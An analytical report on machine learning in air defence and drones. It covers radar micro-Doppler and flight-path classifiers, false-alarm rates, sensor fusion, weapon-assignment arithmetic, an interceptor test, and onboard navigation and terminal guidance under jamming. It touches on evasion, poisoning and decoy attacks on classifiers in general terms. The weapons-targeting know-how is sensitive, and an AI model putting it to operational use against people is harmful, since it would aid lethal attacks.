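# AI robustness in ground-based air defence and remotely piloted aircraft

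## Air defence, drones and the meaning of robustness

Ground-based air defence consists of the sensors, command posts and weapons on the ground that find and stop aircraft, missiles and drones. A drone is an uncrewed aircraft, and together with its control station, data link and crew it forms a remotely piloted air system (RPAS). Armed forces increasingly use machine learning in both. Software fitted to recorded examples sorts radar returns, recognises engine sounds and picks out objects in camera images. Software that works well in the conditions its makers had in mind can do badly in a new place or against an opponent who wants it to fail. Robustness is how well the software keeps working in such situations.

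### One contact, from detection to assessment

Air defenders follow a standard engagement sequence: detect, track, identify, decide, engage, assess. *ATP 3-01.81* (2023), a US Army counter-drone manual that has since had a new edition, lists much the same steps, plus a warning to neighbouring units.

All the steps must fit into a short time. Suppose a radar beside an ammunition depot detects an object 10 km away, heading for the depot at 225 km/h, or about 62 metres a second. It will arrive in 160 seconds. If the depot's gun has a range of 2 km, the crew have a little over two minutes before the object is in range, and then about half a minute to hit it.

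Detection establishes only whether something is there. Radars built to find fast aircraft use a filter called a Doppler gate to remove returns from slow-moving objects, which it recognises by the frequency shift in their echoes. Many drones are slow, so the crew have to let slow returns through to detect them. In *Protecting the Force from Uncrewed Aerial Systems*, a study for the British defence institute RUSI, Watling and Bronk (2024) write that this clutters the display, produces many false returns and greatly increases the crew's workload.

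A single radar return gives an object's position at one moment, and a track is a series of these positions over time. To build a track, the software must estimate which returns came from the same object. If it joins the wrong returns, the crew see a course that no object flew. An accurate track gives the crew the object's speed, height and heading, which they need for every later step.

Identification covers both what an object is and whose it is. Recognising the model may not show whose it is, because both sides may fly the same one. The US Army distinguishes positive identification, which rests on the object's own characteristics, from procedural identification, which rests on where, when and how high it flies. One positive method is identification friend or foe (IFF), a coded radio query to which a friendly aircraft replies. Larger drones can carry the transponder that sends the reply.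 Most quadcopters lack the payload capacity or the power for one, as Watling and Bronk point out, so a missing reply from a quadcopter is weak evidence that it is hostile. Procedural identification can also fail. Iran's Revolutionary Guards once sent an attack drone along the path that American drones used to return to a base in Jordan, and the US air defenders presumed it was friendly. That was a failure of people and procedure, which can happen without a learned model.

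The commander must decide whether to engage and by what means, applying the rules of engagement and considering what lies beneath the flight path. A gun, a net, a laser and a jammer differ in reach and in what else they may damage. Engagement then requires a more exact position than many sensors can supply. A single microphone gives only a bearing, so a camera with a laser rangefinder, or a fire-control radar, has to take over. During assessment, other sensors keep tracking the target in case the shot missed. After a miss at the depot, the crew must decide again with less than half a minute left.

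Defenders can have even less time than in that example. The US Army instructs units to post lookouts 500 metres to 1.5 km away, and a small drone at 70 km/h covers that distance in roughly 25 to 75 seconds. Relaying the warning takes up some of that time, because it travels by radio from platoon to company to battalion to brigade before the brigade can alert everyone else.

### Kinds of drone, and who is flying them

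Common drone terms describe different things. First-person view (FPV) is a way of flying in which a person steers continuously using the picture from the drone's camera. One-way attack is a mission in which the aircraft carries a warhead to its target and does not come back. RPAS and UAS (uncrewed aerial system) refer to the whole system, including ground equipment.

The Pentagon's counter-drone task force sorts drones into three sizes in a handbook released in July 2026, according to Inside Unmanned Systems' *Small Drones, Big Problems* (2026). Small drones, such as quadcopters made by the Chinese company DJI, fly at about 30 to 70 km/h for 15 to 40 minutes. Medium ones, such as the Turkish TB2 and the Iranian Shahed-136, reach 110 to 225 km/h. Large ones, such as the American MQ-9 Reaper, climb to 50,000 feet and can stay up for more than a day.

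These classes are rough. The handbook gives medium drones a range of 240 to 480 km, while Blakcori, in *The Evolving UAS Threat*, written for a NATO-accredited air defence centre, puts the Shahed's at over 2,000 km. The TB2 is a reusable aircraft that watches and fires guided weapons, whereas the Shahed-136 is itself the weapon. Watling and Bronk object to sorting drones by size, speed and altitude because those measurements often don't reveal what a drone is there to do, which is what a defender needs to know. They would also consider its radio emissions, flight profile, silhouette and method of finding its position. They also want battalions to have interceptor drones, which destroy or disable other drones in flight. Interceptors help defenders stop hostile drones, but they also add small friendly aircraft that somebody has to tell apart from the hostile ones.

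The terms for who or what is in control are also inconsistent. The UK Ministry of Defence (2015) complained in a doctrine note, now archived, that "autonomous" and "automated" had widely differing definitions even within the UK. A workable set of definitions distinguishes three kinds of control. In remote piloting, a person makes the flying decisions over a data link. In automation, the machine carries out a routine set beforehand, such as flying a list of waypoints or turning a camera towards a radar contact. In autonomy, the machine chooses between courses of action according to what it senses, within limits that people set. The Pentagon's handbook makes a similar distinction and limits AI to sorting data and flagging anomalies, while people decide what to engage.

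An aircraft can pass through several of these modes in a single flight. A crew may steer a reconnaissance drone outward by radio, lose the link to jamming, and find that the drone has turned for home by itself on a route nobody planned. This is partly why the US directive on autonomous weapons, published with comments by the Washington think tank CNAS (2023), asks for controls that show operators which actions are theirs and which are the system's.

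### Written rules and fitted models

Whether a system is autonomous is separate from whether it uses machine learning. A drone that follows waypoints without a pilot may run entirely on hand-written rules, while a drone under close human control may use a learned model to draw boxes around vehicles on the pilot's screen.

Rule-based automation applies criteria that engineers wrote down. Watling and Bronk suggest some that a programmer could code almost unchanged. A drone that transmits steadily while hovering is probably on reconnaissance. One that transmits constantly while flying a set course at low altitude is probably an FPV drone on its way to a target. One that flies fast and straight without transmitting consistently is probably a one-way attack drone. If such a rule gives a wrong answer, an engineer can find the line responsible and see which case its author failed to foresee.

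Machine learning reaches the same kind of answer from examples. Developers collect recordings of drones, birds, aircraft and empty sky, and give each a label stating the correct answer. These labelled recordings are the training data. A training program then adjusts the model's internal numbers, often millions of them, until its answers mostly match the labels. Nobody writes down the criterion the model uses, and it usually can't be worked out afterwards. It depends on what the recordings contained, including accidents of the collection. If every drone in the set flew on a clear day, the model may use a clear sky as a sign of a drone.

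A classifier is a model that assigns an input to one of several classes. It gives each class a score, such as 0.83 for "attack drone". This score can be treated as a probability only if checks against outcomes support it, for example by showing that about 83 in 100 objects with that score were attack drones. The threshold is the score at which the system raises an alert. A false alarm is a harmless or friendly object reported as a threat, and a missed target is a real threat that goes undetected or is classified as harmless. For a given model, lowering the threshold generally reduces missed targets but increases false alarms. The Doppler gate, which is far older than machine learning, involves the same trade-off.

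The type of error does not reveal the type of software. On a US exercise in March 2024, Watling and Bronk watched a counter-drone system classify all the personal radios of friendly troops in its area as drones and bring down the squadron's communications. These false alarms could have come from a badly written rule or from a model whose training data did not include those radios. Watling and Bronk do not specify which. A faulty rule would need to be corrected, while a model would need new training data and a new round of tests.

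### What robustness means

The European Defence Agency's annex on trustworthy AI uses the definition of robustness in the standard EN ISO/IEC 22989:2022, which is the ability of systems to keep their intended level of performance "under any circumstances". No system meets this definition literally. A camera, for example, cannot classify a drone through thick fog. *Securing AI-based Security Systems* (Scott-Hayward, 2022) gives a more usable definition, which is reliable operation across a range of conditions, including attacks. A claim that a system is robust therefore has to state the intended performance, the range of conditions and how much loss of performance is tolerable.

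Average accuracy is the measure that people most often mistake for robustness. Write A(c) for the share of correct answers in condition c, and w(c) for the share of test cases that came from that condition. Then

average accuracy = sum over all c of w(c) × A(c).

A model is robust to a level a over a set of conditions C if its accuracy A(c) is at least a for every condition c in C. In a hypothetical test of 1,000 images, a model gets 940 of 950 clear-weather images right and 30 of 50 snow images. Its average accuracy is 97 per cent, but a unit operating in snow would get 60 per cent. In practice, a tester would measure false alarms and missed targets separately under each condition, because a single accuracy figure combines them.

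Reliability overlaps with robustness, and Scott-Hayward uses one word to define the other. *Principles into Practice*, a set of ethics cards for UK defence, lists reliable, robust and secure as separate properties, which seems better. A reliable system keeps working over time in the conditions its maker specified. A radar whose cooling fails every week is unreliable, while a classifier that makes the same mistake in every snowfall may run for years without breaking down and still lack robustness.

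Cyber security keeps intruders out of computers, data and networks. This helps prevent poisoning, in which an attacker corrupts the training data or the model before deployment. But an evasion attack needs no break-in, because it changes what a deployed model senses so that the model errs. Scott-Hayward therefore wants ordinary security controls plus ones specific to machine learning, such as training on adversarial examples, which are inputs computed to make a model err.

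Assurance concerns what people are justified in believing about a system. The UK Ministry of Defence's *Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence* (2024) refers to assuring leadership, staff, Parliament and the public that the armed forces are adopting AI safely. A system can be robust before anyone has shown that it is. The usual way to show robustness is an assurance case, which is a structured argument backed by evidence.

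Three cases put some pressure on the definition.

A camera classifier that worked in autumn may start to miss drones against falling snow. If a person can still see the drones in the same images, the images contain enough information to detect them, and the likely cause is distribution shift, a difference between the model's training data and the data it receives in use. This is a robustness failure even though no opponent caused it. If the snow is so thick that a person can't see the drones either, retraining won't help, and the fault is the system's lack of another sensor. If the maker had excluded snow from the operating envelope, the stated conditions within which the system has been shown to work, it would not have claimed that the system worked in snow, but the classifier would still not be robust to it.

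If an opponent uses a decoy and the classifier reports an attack drone, that is also a failure of robustness, because the definition covers interference by an opponent. It is less clear how much of the failure is due to machine learning. If the decoy matches a real attack drone in everything the sensor can measure, a rule or a human operator with the same sensor would make the same mistake. The failure is specific to the learned model when the sensor recorded a difference and the model did not use it.

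In the third case, a jammer cuts a drone's data link, and the classifier on board goes on labelling vehicles correctly. This shows that recognition on this drone doesn't depend on the link, which is a merit of the design. It isn't evidence that the classifier is robust, because the jamming never touched the classifier's input. Without the link, the crew can no longer see the labels, correct them or call the aircraft back. The system therefore still meets a requirement to recognise vehicles, but not a requirement to recognise them under human supervision.

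### Why these settings are hard

Unlike snow, opponents adapt to the classifier. Blakcori cites a RUSI finding that almost all the uncrewed systems used in Ukraine needed alterations and updates every six weeks to stay ahead of electronic warfare tactics. Drones' appearance also changes often, so the targets used in a test may soon be out of date.

Watling and Bronk think that in most cases Ukraine already has the data needed for robust machine-based filtering, and they expect little difficulty in obtaining it. However, the same study describes a library of acoustic signatures, with an algorithm that can tell them apart, as hard to generate and obtain. These views are compatible if recordings of familiar drone types are plentiful but labelled examples of new variants don't exist yet. A drone that passes undetected also leaves no recording to label. Testing on ranges does not fill this gap.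 A 2026 review of the Pentagon's handbook in Small Wars Journal says equipment that worked on the range fails in the field because planners rarely model sensor placement, radio propagation and network delay together. Network delay alone can use up seconds that defenders need to respond.

Short decision times also limit the usual remedy for a doubtful output, which is to have someone check it again. Missing a threat and firing on a friendly aircraft can both be deadly. US Patriot batteries shot down friendly aircraft over Iraq in 2003, and Kuwait saw both kinds of error around the start of March 2026. An Iranian drone hit a US Army operations centre, killing six soldiers. Shortly afterwards, Kuwaiti forces on high alert shot down three American F-15E jets; all six crew members survived. Aktuálně.cz's *Drahý omyl nad Kuvajtem. Tři americké F-15 sestřelil jediný pilot spojenecké stíhačky*, a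 Czech report that draws on The Wall Street Journal, attributes the shots to a single Kuwaiti fighter pilot, although Up in the Sky's *Drie Amerikaanse F-15's verloren door toedoen van één F-18* (2026) adds that investigators were also looking into ground-based systems. They were also examining whether the IFF had worked, whether the Kuwaitis knew the jets' planned routes and whether the two sides had been in contact.

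## What machine learning does in ground-based air defence

Machine learning has entered the engagement sequence mainly at the identification step, where trained models increasingly pick out the few drones among several thousand moving objects. Radars still detect and track objects largely with equations that engineers wrote, and people still make most of the decisions that follow identification.

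### Detection and tracking

A radar sends out radio waves and picks up their echoes. To separate an object from background noise, the software typically compares the strength of each echo with the average around it. It reports a detection if the difference exceeds a limit that engineers chose, so this step involves no training.

Small drones are difficult for this method. Ahmad, Rogers and colleagues (2024), in *A Review of Automatic Classification of Drones Using Radar*, point out that a very small drone can have a radar cross-section (a measure of how strongly an object reflects radar waves) far below 0.01 square metres. A radar sensitive enough to detect it will also detect birds. Many drones fly slower than 10 metres a second and only 30 to 150 metres up, where buildings block the radar beam and cars and roof fans add echoes.

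The tracker then joins detections into tracks. It predicts where each object should be at the next update, looks for a detection near that point and corrects its estimate. The prediction comes from a motion model, such as an equation for flight at constant speed or in a steady turn. A drone that turns abruptly can leave the predicted area. The tracker then drops it and later opens a new track, as if for a new object. Researchers have tried replacing the equations with a neural network. Mehta, Bolic and colleagues cite one such tracker in *Tracking and Classification of Drones and Birds at a Far Distance*, but its developers tested it only on simulated data.

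Classification has become automatic because radars form so many tracks. Ahmad and colleagues counted the tracks that Gamekeeper, a drone-detection radar made by Thales, formed at six sites in Britain and France. It averaged between about 6,500 and 11,200 tracks an hour over a quarter-circle out to 7.5 km, with peaks above 15,000, and hardly any of the tracks were drones.

### From an echo to a class score

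When an object moves towards a radar, its echo comes back at a slightly higher frequency than the radar sent out. This is the Doppler shift:

shift = 2 × speed towards the radar ÷ wavelength.

With a wavelength of 25 cm, a drone approaching at 15 metres a second shifts the echo by 120 hertz.

The rotor blades also move, much faster than the body. The tip of a 17 cm blade turning 5,000 times a minute moves at about 89 metres a second, towards the radar on one side of the hub and away from it on the other. Seen edge-on, the rotor spreads part of the echo over roughly 710 hertz on either side of the body's shift, in a pattern called micro-Doppler. Because the blades turn regularly, the energy collects in evenly spaced lines, about 167 hertz apart for a two-bladed rotor at that speed. A bird's wings beat far more slowly. They can also produce a complicated pattern if the radar's wavelength is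 short enough, but it looks quite different from a rotor's.

Software makes the pattern visible by cutting the signal into short stretches and measuring the energy at each frequency in each one. The results are placed side by side to form a spectrogram, a picture with time along one axis, frequency along the other and brightness showing strength. Ahmad and colleagues show spectrograms of a DJI quadcopter and a bird, both 1.5 to 2 km from the radar. The quadcopter's has faint lines on both sides of the bright trace left by its body, while the bird's has only the bright trace.

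Once the echo has been converted into an image, image-recognition software can classify it. The usual choice is a convolutional neural network, which slides small grids of numbers, called filters, across the image. Each filter gives a high output wherever the image resembles the filter's pattern, and later layers combine these outputs to detect larger patterns. If evenly spaced lines distinguish drones from birds in the training data, some filters will probably learn to respond to those lines without being programmed to do so.

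The last layer produces one raw number z for each class. A function called softmax turns these numbers into scores that add up to 1:

score for class i = exp(z_i) ÷ sum over all classes j of exp(z_j).

If the raw numbers are 2.0 for "drone" and 0.4 for "bird", the scores are 0.83 and 0.17. The scores always add up to 1, so a network with only these two classes must divide that total between them even when the object is a ventilation fan.

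A classifier's scores also change during a flight. Ahmad and colleagues ran three classifiers on the same quadcopter recording. One combined micro-Doppler with flight features and averaged its outputs over time, one processed 5.5 seconds of spectrogram at once, and one classified each 0.27-second update separately. All three recognised the drone reasonably well at a threshold of 50 per cent, but their scores rose and fell as the quality of the echo changed.

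Micro-Doppler's main weakness is that it is faint. A rotor's echo can be 15 to 20 decibels (30 to 100 times) weaker than the body's, and it fades quickly with distance. Plastic or carbon blades weaken it further. Mehta and colleagues call micro-Doppler undetectable beyond 500 metres and usable only with metal rotors. However, the quadcopter spectrogram was taken from 1.5 km or more, so the 500-metre limit is not a general rule and seems to depend on the radar and the drone. Air-conditioning units, generators and roof fans also cause false positives because they have rotating parts.

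Before neural networks, engineers classified radar targets with hand-written rules about size, height and speed, or with signal-processing methods that search a spectrum for regular spacing. It is hard to establish how much learning improves on these methods. White et al. (2023) measured the width of the spectrum, fed that one feature to a simple classifier and got 83 per cent accuracy on recordings of single targets. Their neural network got 89 per cent, but on a larger and harder set that included recordings of several targets at once. The six-point difference therefore doesn't measure the benefit of the network, which could well be larger.

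Researchers are also trying to learn more from the same signal than whether an object is a drone. The number of blades and their speed can indicate the drone's model. A loaded drone generally has to spin its rotors faster, and a sudden change in rotor speed may mean that it has dropped something.

Ahmad and colleagues write that fielded radars increasingly use machine learning. The details are mostly trade secrets. Gamekeeper's classifier, for example, is proprietary, and they warn against taking the results of their experimental algorithms as a description of the product.

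### Classifying from the flight path alone

If the rotor lines are too faint, software can still classify an object by the way it flies. It calculates features such as speed, acceleration, height and how sharply the path curves, and passes their averages and variation to a classifier. Over several minutes, larger patterns may also appear, such as the straight legs that survey drones often fly between waypoints or the swooping of birds.

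Mehta and colleagues built a classifier of this kind for ranges above 500 metres and described it in a paper published by NATO's science organisation. Their tracker runs several motion models in parallel, for steady speed, steady acceleration and two sorts of turn, and continually estimates which one fits best. The best-fitting model changes more often for a bird than for a drone. On a measure of this switching, three pigeon flights scored between 0.50 and 0.62, and three drone flights between 0.32 and 0.45. A decision tree, which is a series of yes-or-no questions with cut-off values set in training, then uses this measure and the ordinary flight features to classify the target.

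The results depend heavily on the data:

| Data | Where the tracks came from | Accuracy of the decision tree |
|---|---|---|
| GPS tracks | 11 pigeon flights and 11 drone flights | 97.4% |
| Artificial tracks | Generated from motion equations | 97% |
| Radar tracks | Real birds and drones, in 5-second pieces | 83.3% |

The artificial tracks made the task easy because the birds turned at an average of 0.3 radians a second and the drones at 0.05, and the classifier uses turn rate as a feature.

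The radar result is the one that matters for air defence, but it is weaker than it looks. The set contained 1,038 bird tracks and 3,115 drone tracks, so labelling every track a drone would have scored 75 per cent. The paper doesn't state whether pieces of the same flight appeared in both the training set and the test set, which would have raised the score. The experiment changed the length of the pieces and the radar noise at the same time, so part of the drop from 97 per cent may come from using five-second pieces, which may be too short to contain a revealing turn.

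A master's thesis from Delft, written with Thales, had a similar problem. In *Classification of Birds and Drones Exploiting Kinematic Properties for Surveillance Radars*, Tsakirakis (2022) reported over 98 per cent accuracy for flights of every length he tried, from 4 to 30 seconds. But his drone tracks came from a simulator and his bird tracks from GPS tags on real birds, so a classifier could do well partly by telling simulator output from GPS recordings. He also used tracks from a real portable radar, but most had no labels, so he had software group similar tracks together and compared the groups with some known drone flights. That method does not give an accuracy figure to compare with the 98 per cent.

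Ahmad and colleagues are less optimistic about flight paths. They write that the flight features of birds and small drones overlap a great deal, so a classifier that relies on these features alone can perform rather poorly. The 83 per cent on real radar tracks fits that view better than the 97 per cent does. Flight features are probably most useful in combination with micro-Doppler, as in the review.

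### Why accuracy is the wrong measure

The review argues mainly that operators can't judge from the figures researchers report what a shift in front of the screen will be like. Researchers usually report accuracy or similar general-purpose measures, and Ahmad and colleagues note in their abstract that the tests often use simulated data or drones with strong, clean echoes.

The reason is simple arithmetic:

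false alarms per hour = harmless tracks per hour × share of them reported as drones.

With 8,000 harmless tracks an hour, a system that misclassifies one in a thousand produces eight false alarms an hour, though its accuracy can still be above 95 per cent. Some buyers ask for no more than one false alarm a day, which at the same rate of traffic allows one error in 192,000 tracks.

Ahmad and colleagues propose measures closer to the operator's concerns: the number of separate objects that set off a false alarm each hour, the share of drones that the classifier recognises at least once, and the time from the start of a drone's track until the classifier first recognises it. They calculate these figures separately for every recording before averaging, so that testers can find a site where the classifier does badly.

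The test used 25 recordings of drone trials, about four hours in total, with more than 55,000 tracks. Each recording contained one drone carrying GPS, so its true position was known. The drones weighed about 1 to 10 kg, and more than half the flights took place beyond 3 km.

| Measure | Average result |
|---|---|
| Accuracy | 97% |
| Updates at which the classifier recognised the drone | 83% |
| Drones recognised at least once | 98% |
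| Delay before first recognition | 9.15 seconds |
| False alarms per 100 tracks | 0.03 |
| False alarms per hour | 3.4 |

Even a rate as low as three false alarms per 10,000 tracks produces about 82 false alarms a day, and each one may require somebody to point a camera and look. The nine-second delay also matters, because the object heading for the depot in the earlier example would cover about 570 metres in that time.

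The authors conclude that a radar alone cannot realistically meet a limit of one false alarm every few days while still recognising very small drones in built-up surroundings. Four of the nine work for Thales, which sells such a radar, so the finding is inconvenient for them. The evidence is limited, because twenty-five flights are few for estimating how often a classifier misses a drone entirely, and the drones belonged to the testers. Recognition also fell as echoes grew weaker. But the argument about false alarms does not depend on these test results, because it follows from the number of harmless objects in the sky.

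### What other sensors add

Radar's advantage is that it covers a wide area at long range, day and night, in nearly all weather. The usual way to deal with its false alarms is to have it direct another sensor to check the detected object.

A person or a trained model can recognise a shape in a camera image. Cameras are cheap, and object recognition is among the most developed uses of machine learning, but fog and rain degrade the picture. A camera with enough zoom to identify a small drone covers only a small patch of sky, so it needs another source of information about where to point.

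Acoustic sensors detect drones by the sound of their motors and propellers. They work in darkness and fog and don't need a clear line of sight, so they are useful behind a hill or among buildings. Background noise interferes with them, and the software needs recordings of each type of drone and of the birds it might confuse with one. Some systems compare the sound with a stored library, and others use a trained neural network.

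Radio receivers detect the signals between a drone and its controller. They are inexpensive and have a long range, but Mehta and colleagues consider them unsuitable for drones that fly autonomously, since a receiver cannot detect a drone that transmits nothing. Systems that use receivers can also misidentify other transmitters as drones, as the counter-drone system on the US exercise in March 2024 did with friendly troops' radios.

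### One air picture

Command software combines the sensors' reports into an air picture, a single map on which each object should appear once. It first converts all reports to the same clock and coordinates, then determines which reports belong to the same object. For example, a radar may have a track to the north-east while a microphone picks up a motor in roughly that direction, and the software has to determine whether both come from one object. An error can give a bird the identity of a drone, or show one drone as two.

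For matched reports, the software combines positions by giving more weight to the more precise sensor. It can combine identities with Bayes' rule:

new odds = old odds × evidence from sensor 1 × evidence from sensor 2.

The strength of a sensor's evidence is the chance of its report if the object is a drone, divided by the chance of the same report if it is not. Suppose one track in 1,000 is a drone, so the odds are about 1 to 1,000. A radar report that is 40 times more likely from a drone than from another object multiplies the odds by 40, giving 40 to 1,000, or a probability of about 4 per cent. A camera report that is 50 times more likely from a drone then raises the odds to 2 to 1, or about 67 per cent. Multiplying the odds in this way assumes that the two sensors don't make the same mistakes for the same reason.

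None of this requires machine learning, although trained classifiers often supply the inputs. Much of the practical work is getting equipment from different makers to exchange messages. The British defence laboratory Dstl developed a standard for this called SAPIENT. Dstl's *Security breach averted* credits SAPIENT with a crucial role in the interception of numerous unauthorised drones by Dutch forces at the NATO summit in The Hague in June 2025. That is the developer's own account, and it gives no figures for false alarms or missed drones. A message standard also can't correct a wrong label, and it delivers that label faster and to more people.

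### Ranking threats and proposing a weapon

When there are several hostile objects in the air picture, software can help the commander decide which to deal with first. A conventional program ranks them by rules based on each object's type, the value of the assets it threatens, and estimates of when it could reach them and how close it will pass.

Proposing weapons is a separate calculation, which mathematicians have studied since the 1950s. The program looks for the assignment with the lowest expected loss:

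expected loss = sum over threats j of V_j × the chance that every weapon assigned to j misses.

V_j is the damage that threat j would do if it got through. Suppose one drone is heading for a fuel store (V = 10) and another for an empty shed (V = 2). The defenders have a gun that hits 70 per cent of the time and an interceptor drone that hits 50 per cent of the time. Using both against the first drone gives an expected loss of 10 × 0.3 × 0.5 + 2 = 3.5. Using the gun on the first and the interceptor on the second gives 10 × 0.3 + 2 × 0.5 = 4. The program would propose the first option. If the shed were worth 4, it would propose the second. People choose these values, and the hit rates come from trials or estimates, so errors in either can lead to a bad proposal.

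The number of possible assignments grows very quickly with the number of weapons and threats. Ten weapons and ten threats allow ten billion assignments if every weapon has to take one target. Programs therefore use shortcuts, and researchers have trained models in simulation to find good assignments faster.

Learned threat ranking seems to be further from use than learned classification. Ahmad and colleagues list it as a future prospect. They describe statistical methods that use flight paths to estimate whether a drone is heading for a prohibited zone, or which drone is leading a swarm. A sign that a drone is carrying a load could raise the estimated likelihood of hostile intent.

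Manufacturers describe their products too vaguely to show how far they use machine learning. Unmanned Airspace's *Dutch Ministry of Defence awards C-UAS contract to Anduril* describes Lattice, the American company Anduril's software, as a network that "autonomously helps the operator defeat the threat". That could mean a trained model that ranks targets, a set of rules, or a display that shows the right camera image. Kongsberg, a Norwegian manufacturer, also has a contract to connect the Dutch Skyranger 30 mobile air defence system to the same network as the country's NASAMS and NOMADS systems. This gives a commander more weapons to choose from, but the company's announcement is no evidence that a trained model chooses between them.

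A ranking program can follow its rules correctly and still produce bad recommendations. If the radar classifier labels an attack drone as a bird, the drone is left off the list of threats, and the program finds the best assignment for an incomplete list. An investigator who examined only the ranking software would miss the error because it occurred in the classifier.

### A whole chain: the Intelic test

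In late September 2026, the Amsterdam company Intelic tested a chain of systems for detecting and intercepting drones, from radar to interceptor, at a disused airbase on the Dutch coast. Military Times reports that Intelic's software, Nexus, used radars, cameras and other sensors from several companies to identify an incoming object as an enemy attack. A reconnaissance drone then used image recognition to confirm that the object was an enemy drone. A person decided to launch, and an interceptor drone with its own AI guidance hit the mock target. Engineers ran the test from a mobile command post, where one control panel let them select and operate each component.

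Image recognition and the interceptor's guidance are the parts most likely to use trained models. It is less clear whether Nexus itself uses them. In IO+'s *Intelic AI rewrites rules of drone warfare with unified command* (2025), Intelic's Miel van den Brekel described it as a user interface plus a program running on a small computer aboard each drone. He emphasised simple automation that soldiers find predictable. Nexus may therefore have used a trained model, written rules or both to combine the sensor data and identify the target as hostile.

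Having the reconnaissance drone take a second look is a sensible way to deal with radar false alarms, but it takes time because the drone has to get within camera range. It also can't fully establish whose drone the target is, since image recognition identifies only the type. In this test, the engineers already knew that the target was playing the enemy.

The published accounts describe a successful interception but don't give the number of attempts, false alarms or missed targets, or the time from detection to launch. They also don't mention any birds or friendly drones in the area. The test is good evidence that the components can work together, but it can't be used to estimate how often they would do so in crowded airspace.

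Intelic's founder, Maurits Korthals Altes, said that the process could be fully autonomous, but the company didn't demonstrate this, because a person made the launch decision. He also thinks AI could advise commanders who have only seconds to decide whether to fire on a jet-propelled drone. According to LB.ua's *Нідерландська Intelic випробувала ШІ-систему перехоплення дронів і впроваджує її в Україні* (2026), which draws on Reuters, Intelic engineer Anika Kempter said that communication between people in Ukraine can take several minutes between detecting a drone and trying to shoot it down, and that automation shortens this. The claim is plausible, as Military Times describes units that still pass on some decisions by chat app or telephone. But most of the time saved would come from sending data automatically, which ordinary software can do.

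Nexus has been in use in Ukraine since 2025, according to Tech.eu's *Netherlands adopts software-first strategy for military drones in multimillion-euro Intelic partnership* (2026). Its users there were mostly drone operators, so this is weak evidence about air defence. Accounts also differ on whether the Dutch contract is for air defence. Military Times describes a €30 million deal to upgrade Dutch air defences, but the responsible ministers say the purpose is software for using drones on the battlefield, in a letter to parliament published as the Dutch Ministry of Defence's *Brief van de minister en staatssecretaris van Defensie* (2026). They add that there is sometimes no finished European solution to buy for defence against drones, and that the Netherlands has few places to test one under realistic conditions, such as with live ammunition or disrupted GPS. They hope to test more in Latvia.

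## What machine learning does aboard drones and interceptors

Aboard drones, trained models mostly do work that pilots used to do by eye and hand. They find an object in the camera image, track it and help steer towards it. Kateryna Bondar, a researcher at the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), interviewed Ukrainian officials, soldiers and manufacturers for *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*. She concluded that AI had taken over some of the pilot's work but that no drone in the war was fully autonomous. AI use has since grown, especially on interceptor drones, but a person still chose the target in most of the cases described up to late November 2026.

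### Why jamming moves work onto the aircraft

An FPV pilot needs a radio link to receive video from the drone and send it commands. A jammer overwhelms that link with radio noise. According to CSIS, Russian units use large jammers that cover wide areas and portable ones that protect a vehicle or position out to 200 or 300 metres. A drone flying at 60 km/h takes about 15 seconds to cross the last 250 metres, when the pilot most needs the video. Hills, buildings and Ukraine's own jammers can also cut the link.

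A computer on the drone can take over when the pilot loses the radio link. The main alternative is fibre-optic cable, which carries the pilot's commands despite jamming and leaves the pilot in charge of every movement. *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet* (Institute for the Study of War, 2025) reports that both armies turned to cable after having trouble with machine-vision drones in 2024 and early 2025. Bondar told the Financial Times that the popularity of such a "primitive" fix proved how hard AI software is.

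Some of the functions moved onto the aircraft do not use machine learning. VGI-9, a widely used Ukrainian guidance system, has a cruise control that holds height, speed and direction through a jammed area. If a drone in this mode flies into a hill, the fault lies with a simple rule or with the person who switched the mode on.

### Finding the way by camera

Jamming also blocks satellite navigation, and an opponent can send false signals instead. A camera can replace the satellites in two ways. In visual odometry, software measures how the ground moves across the picture and adds up the movements to estimate the drone's position. The errors also add up, so if the estimate drifts by 2 per cent of the distance flown, the drone is a kilometre off after 50 km. In map matching, software compares the picture with stored satellite images and corrects the estimate. An industry representative told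 CSIS that some Ukrainian long-range attack drones navigate this way to cross a 60 km-wide strip of jamming along the border.

Both methods need ground with recognisable features. The American company Skydio could at first use camera navigation only below 30 metres, because the picture from higher up contained too few of them. It later raised the limit to 300 metres. Fresh snow or a flood can make the ground look unlike the stored image, and weather can also spoil the camera's picture. In a test described in the Kyiv Independent's *AI drones in Ukraine*, light rain blurred the camera of a cheap attack drone and sent it off course for some 20 minutes. The operators did not intervene, and the drone eventually found its practice target.

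Trained models do only part of this work. Skydio extended its range partly by improving older geometric methods, and the American firm Shield AI uses statistical optimisation to combine camera, GPS and motion-sensor data. An investigator would have to find out which part failed before blaming machine learning for a lost drone.

### Finding an object and keeping hold of it

An object detector replaces the pilot's search of the screen. It draws boxes around possible objects in each video frame and gives each one a class and a confidence score. According to CSIS, the detection range in combat is usually about 1 km, up from 300 metres in earlier systems, and reaches 2 km in the best conditions. But a Ukrainian manufacturer quoted by the Institute for the Study of War said in May 2025 that FPV cameras could not recognise targets at 500 metres.

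The camera probably explains much of the difference. A Shahed is about 2.5 metres across. In a picture 1,280 pixels wide that covers 60 degrees, it would be about three pixels wide at 1 km and eleven at 250 metres.

Cheap cameras also limit what a model can learn. Bondar told the Kyiv Independent that most of Ukraine's wartime footage comes from cheap analogue cameras. She said that models can distinguish a tank from a person, but that developers have not solved the problem of telling a Russian soldier from a Ukrainian one, or a soldier from a civilian.

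Her study is less clear about decoys. In the summary she claims that AI software counters decoys and camouflage that deceive the human eye, but in a later chapter she lists inflatable tanks among the things that confuse recognition algorithms. Both may be true of different models and decoys, but she gives no error rates that would settle the question.

Once somebody has chosen an object, a tracker has to find it again in every new frame. Simple trackers search for the same patch of pixels, so they fail if a vehicle drives into shade or behind trees and the patch changes. The Fourth Law, a Ukrainian company, uses a neural network to recognise the vehicle itself. Its founder, Yaroslav Azhnyuk, counts this among the biggest improvements in his product.

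A tracker can also slip from the chosen object to something near it. The Institute for the Study of War describes combat footage, published in January 2024, of a Russian Lancet drone that locked onto an armoured vehicle and at the last moment veered into a pile of debris. The clip shows that a drone can miss a correctly chosen target, but not how often this happened or whether a learned model was responsible. Opponents can also cause such slips deliberately.

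### The last seconds

Terminal guidance turns the object's position in the picture into steering commands. It takes over steering from the pilot, whose commands are delayed by the radio link. CSIS reports delays of two to three seconds, in which a truck at 60 km/h moves 33 to 50 metres. Software on the drone can correct its course many times a second. Bondar expects interceptors to benefit particularly, because some Shaheds now manoeuvre to avoid them and a distant operator can't feel gusts of wind.

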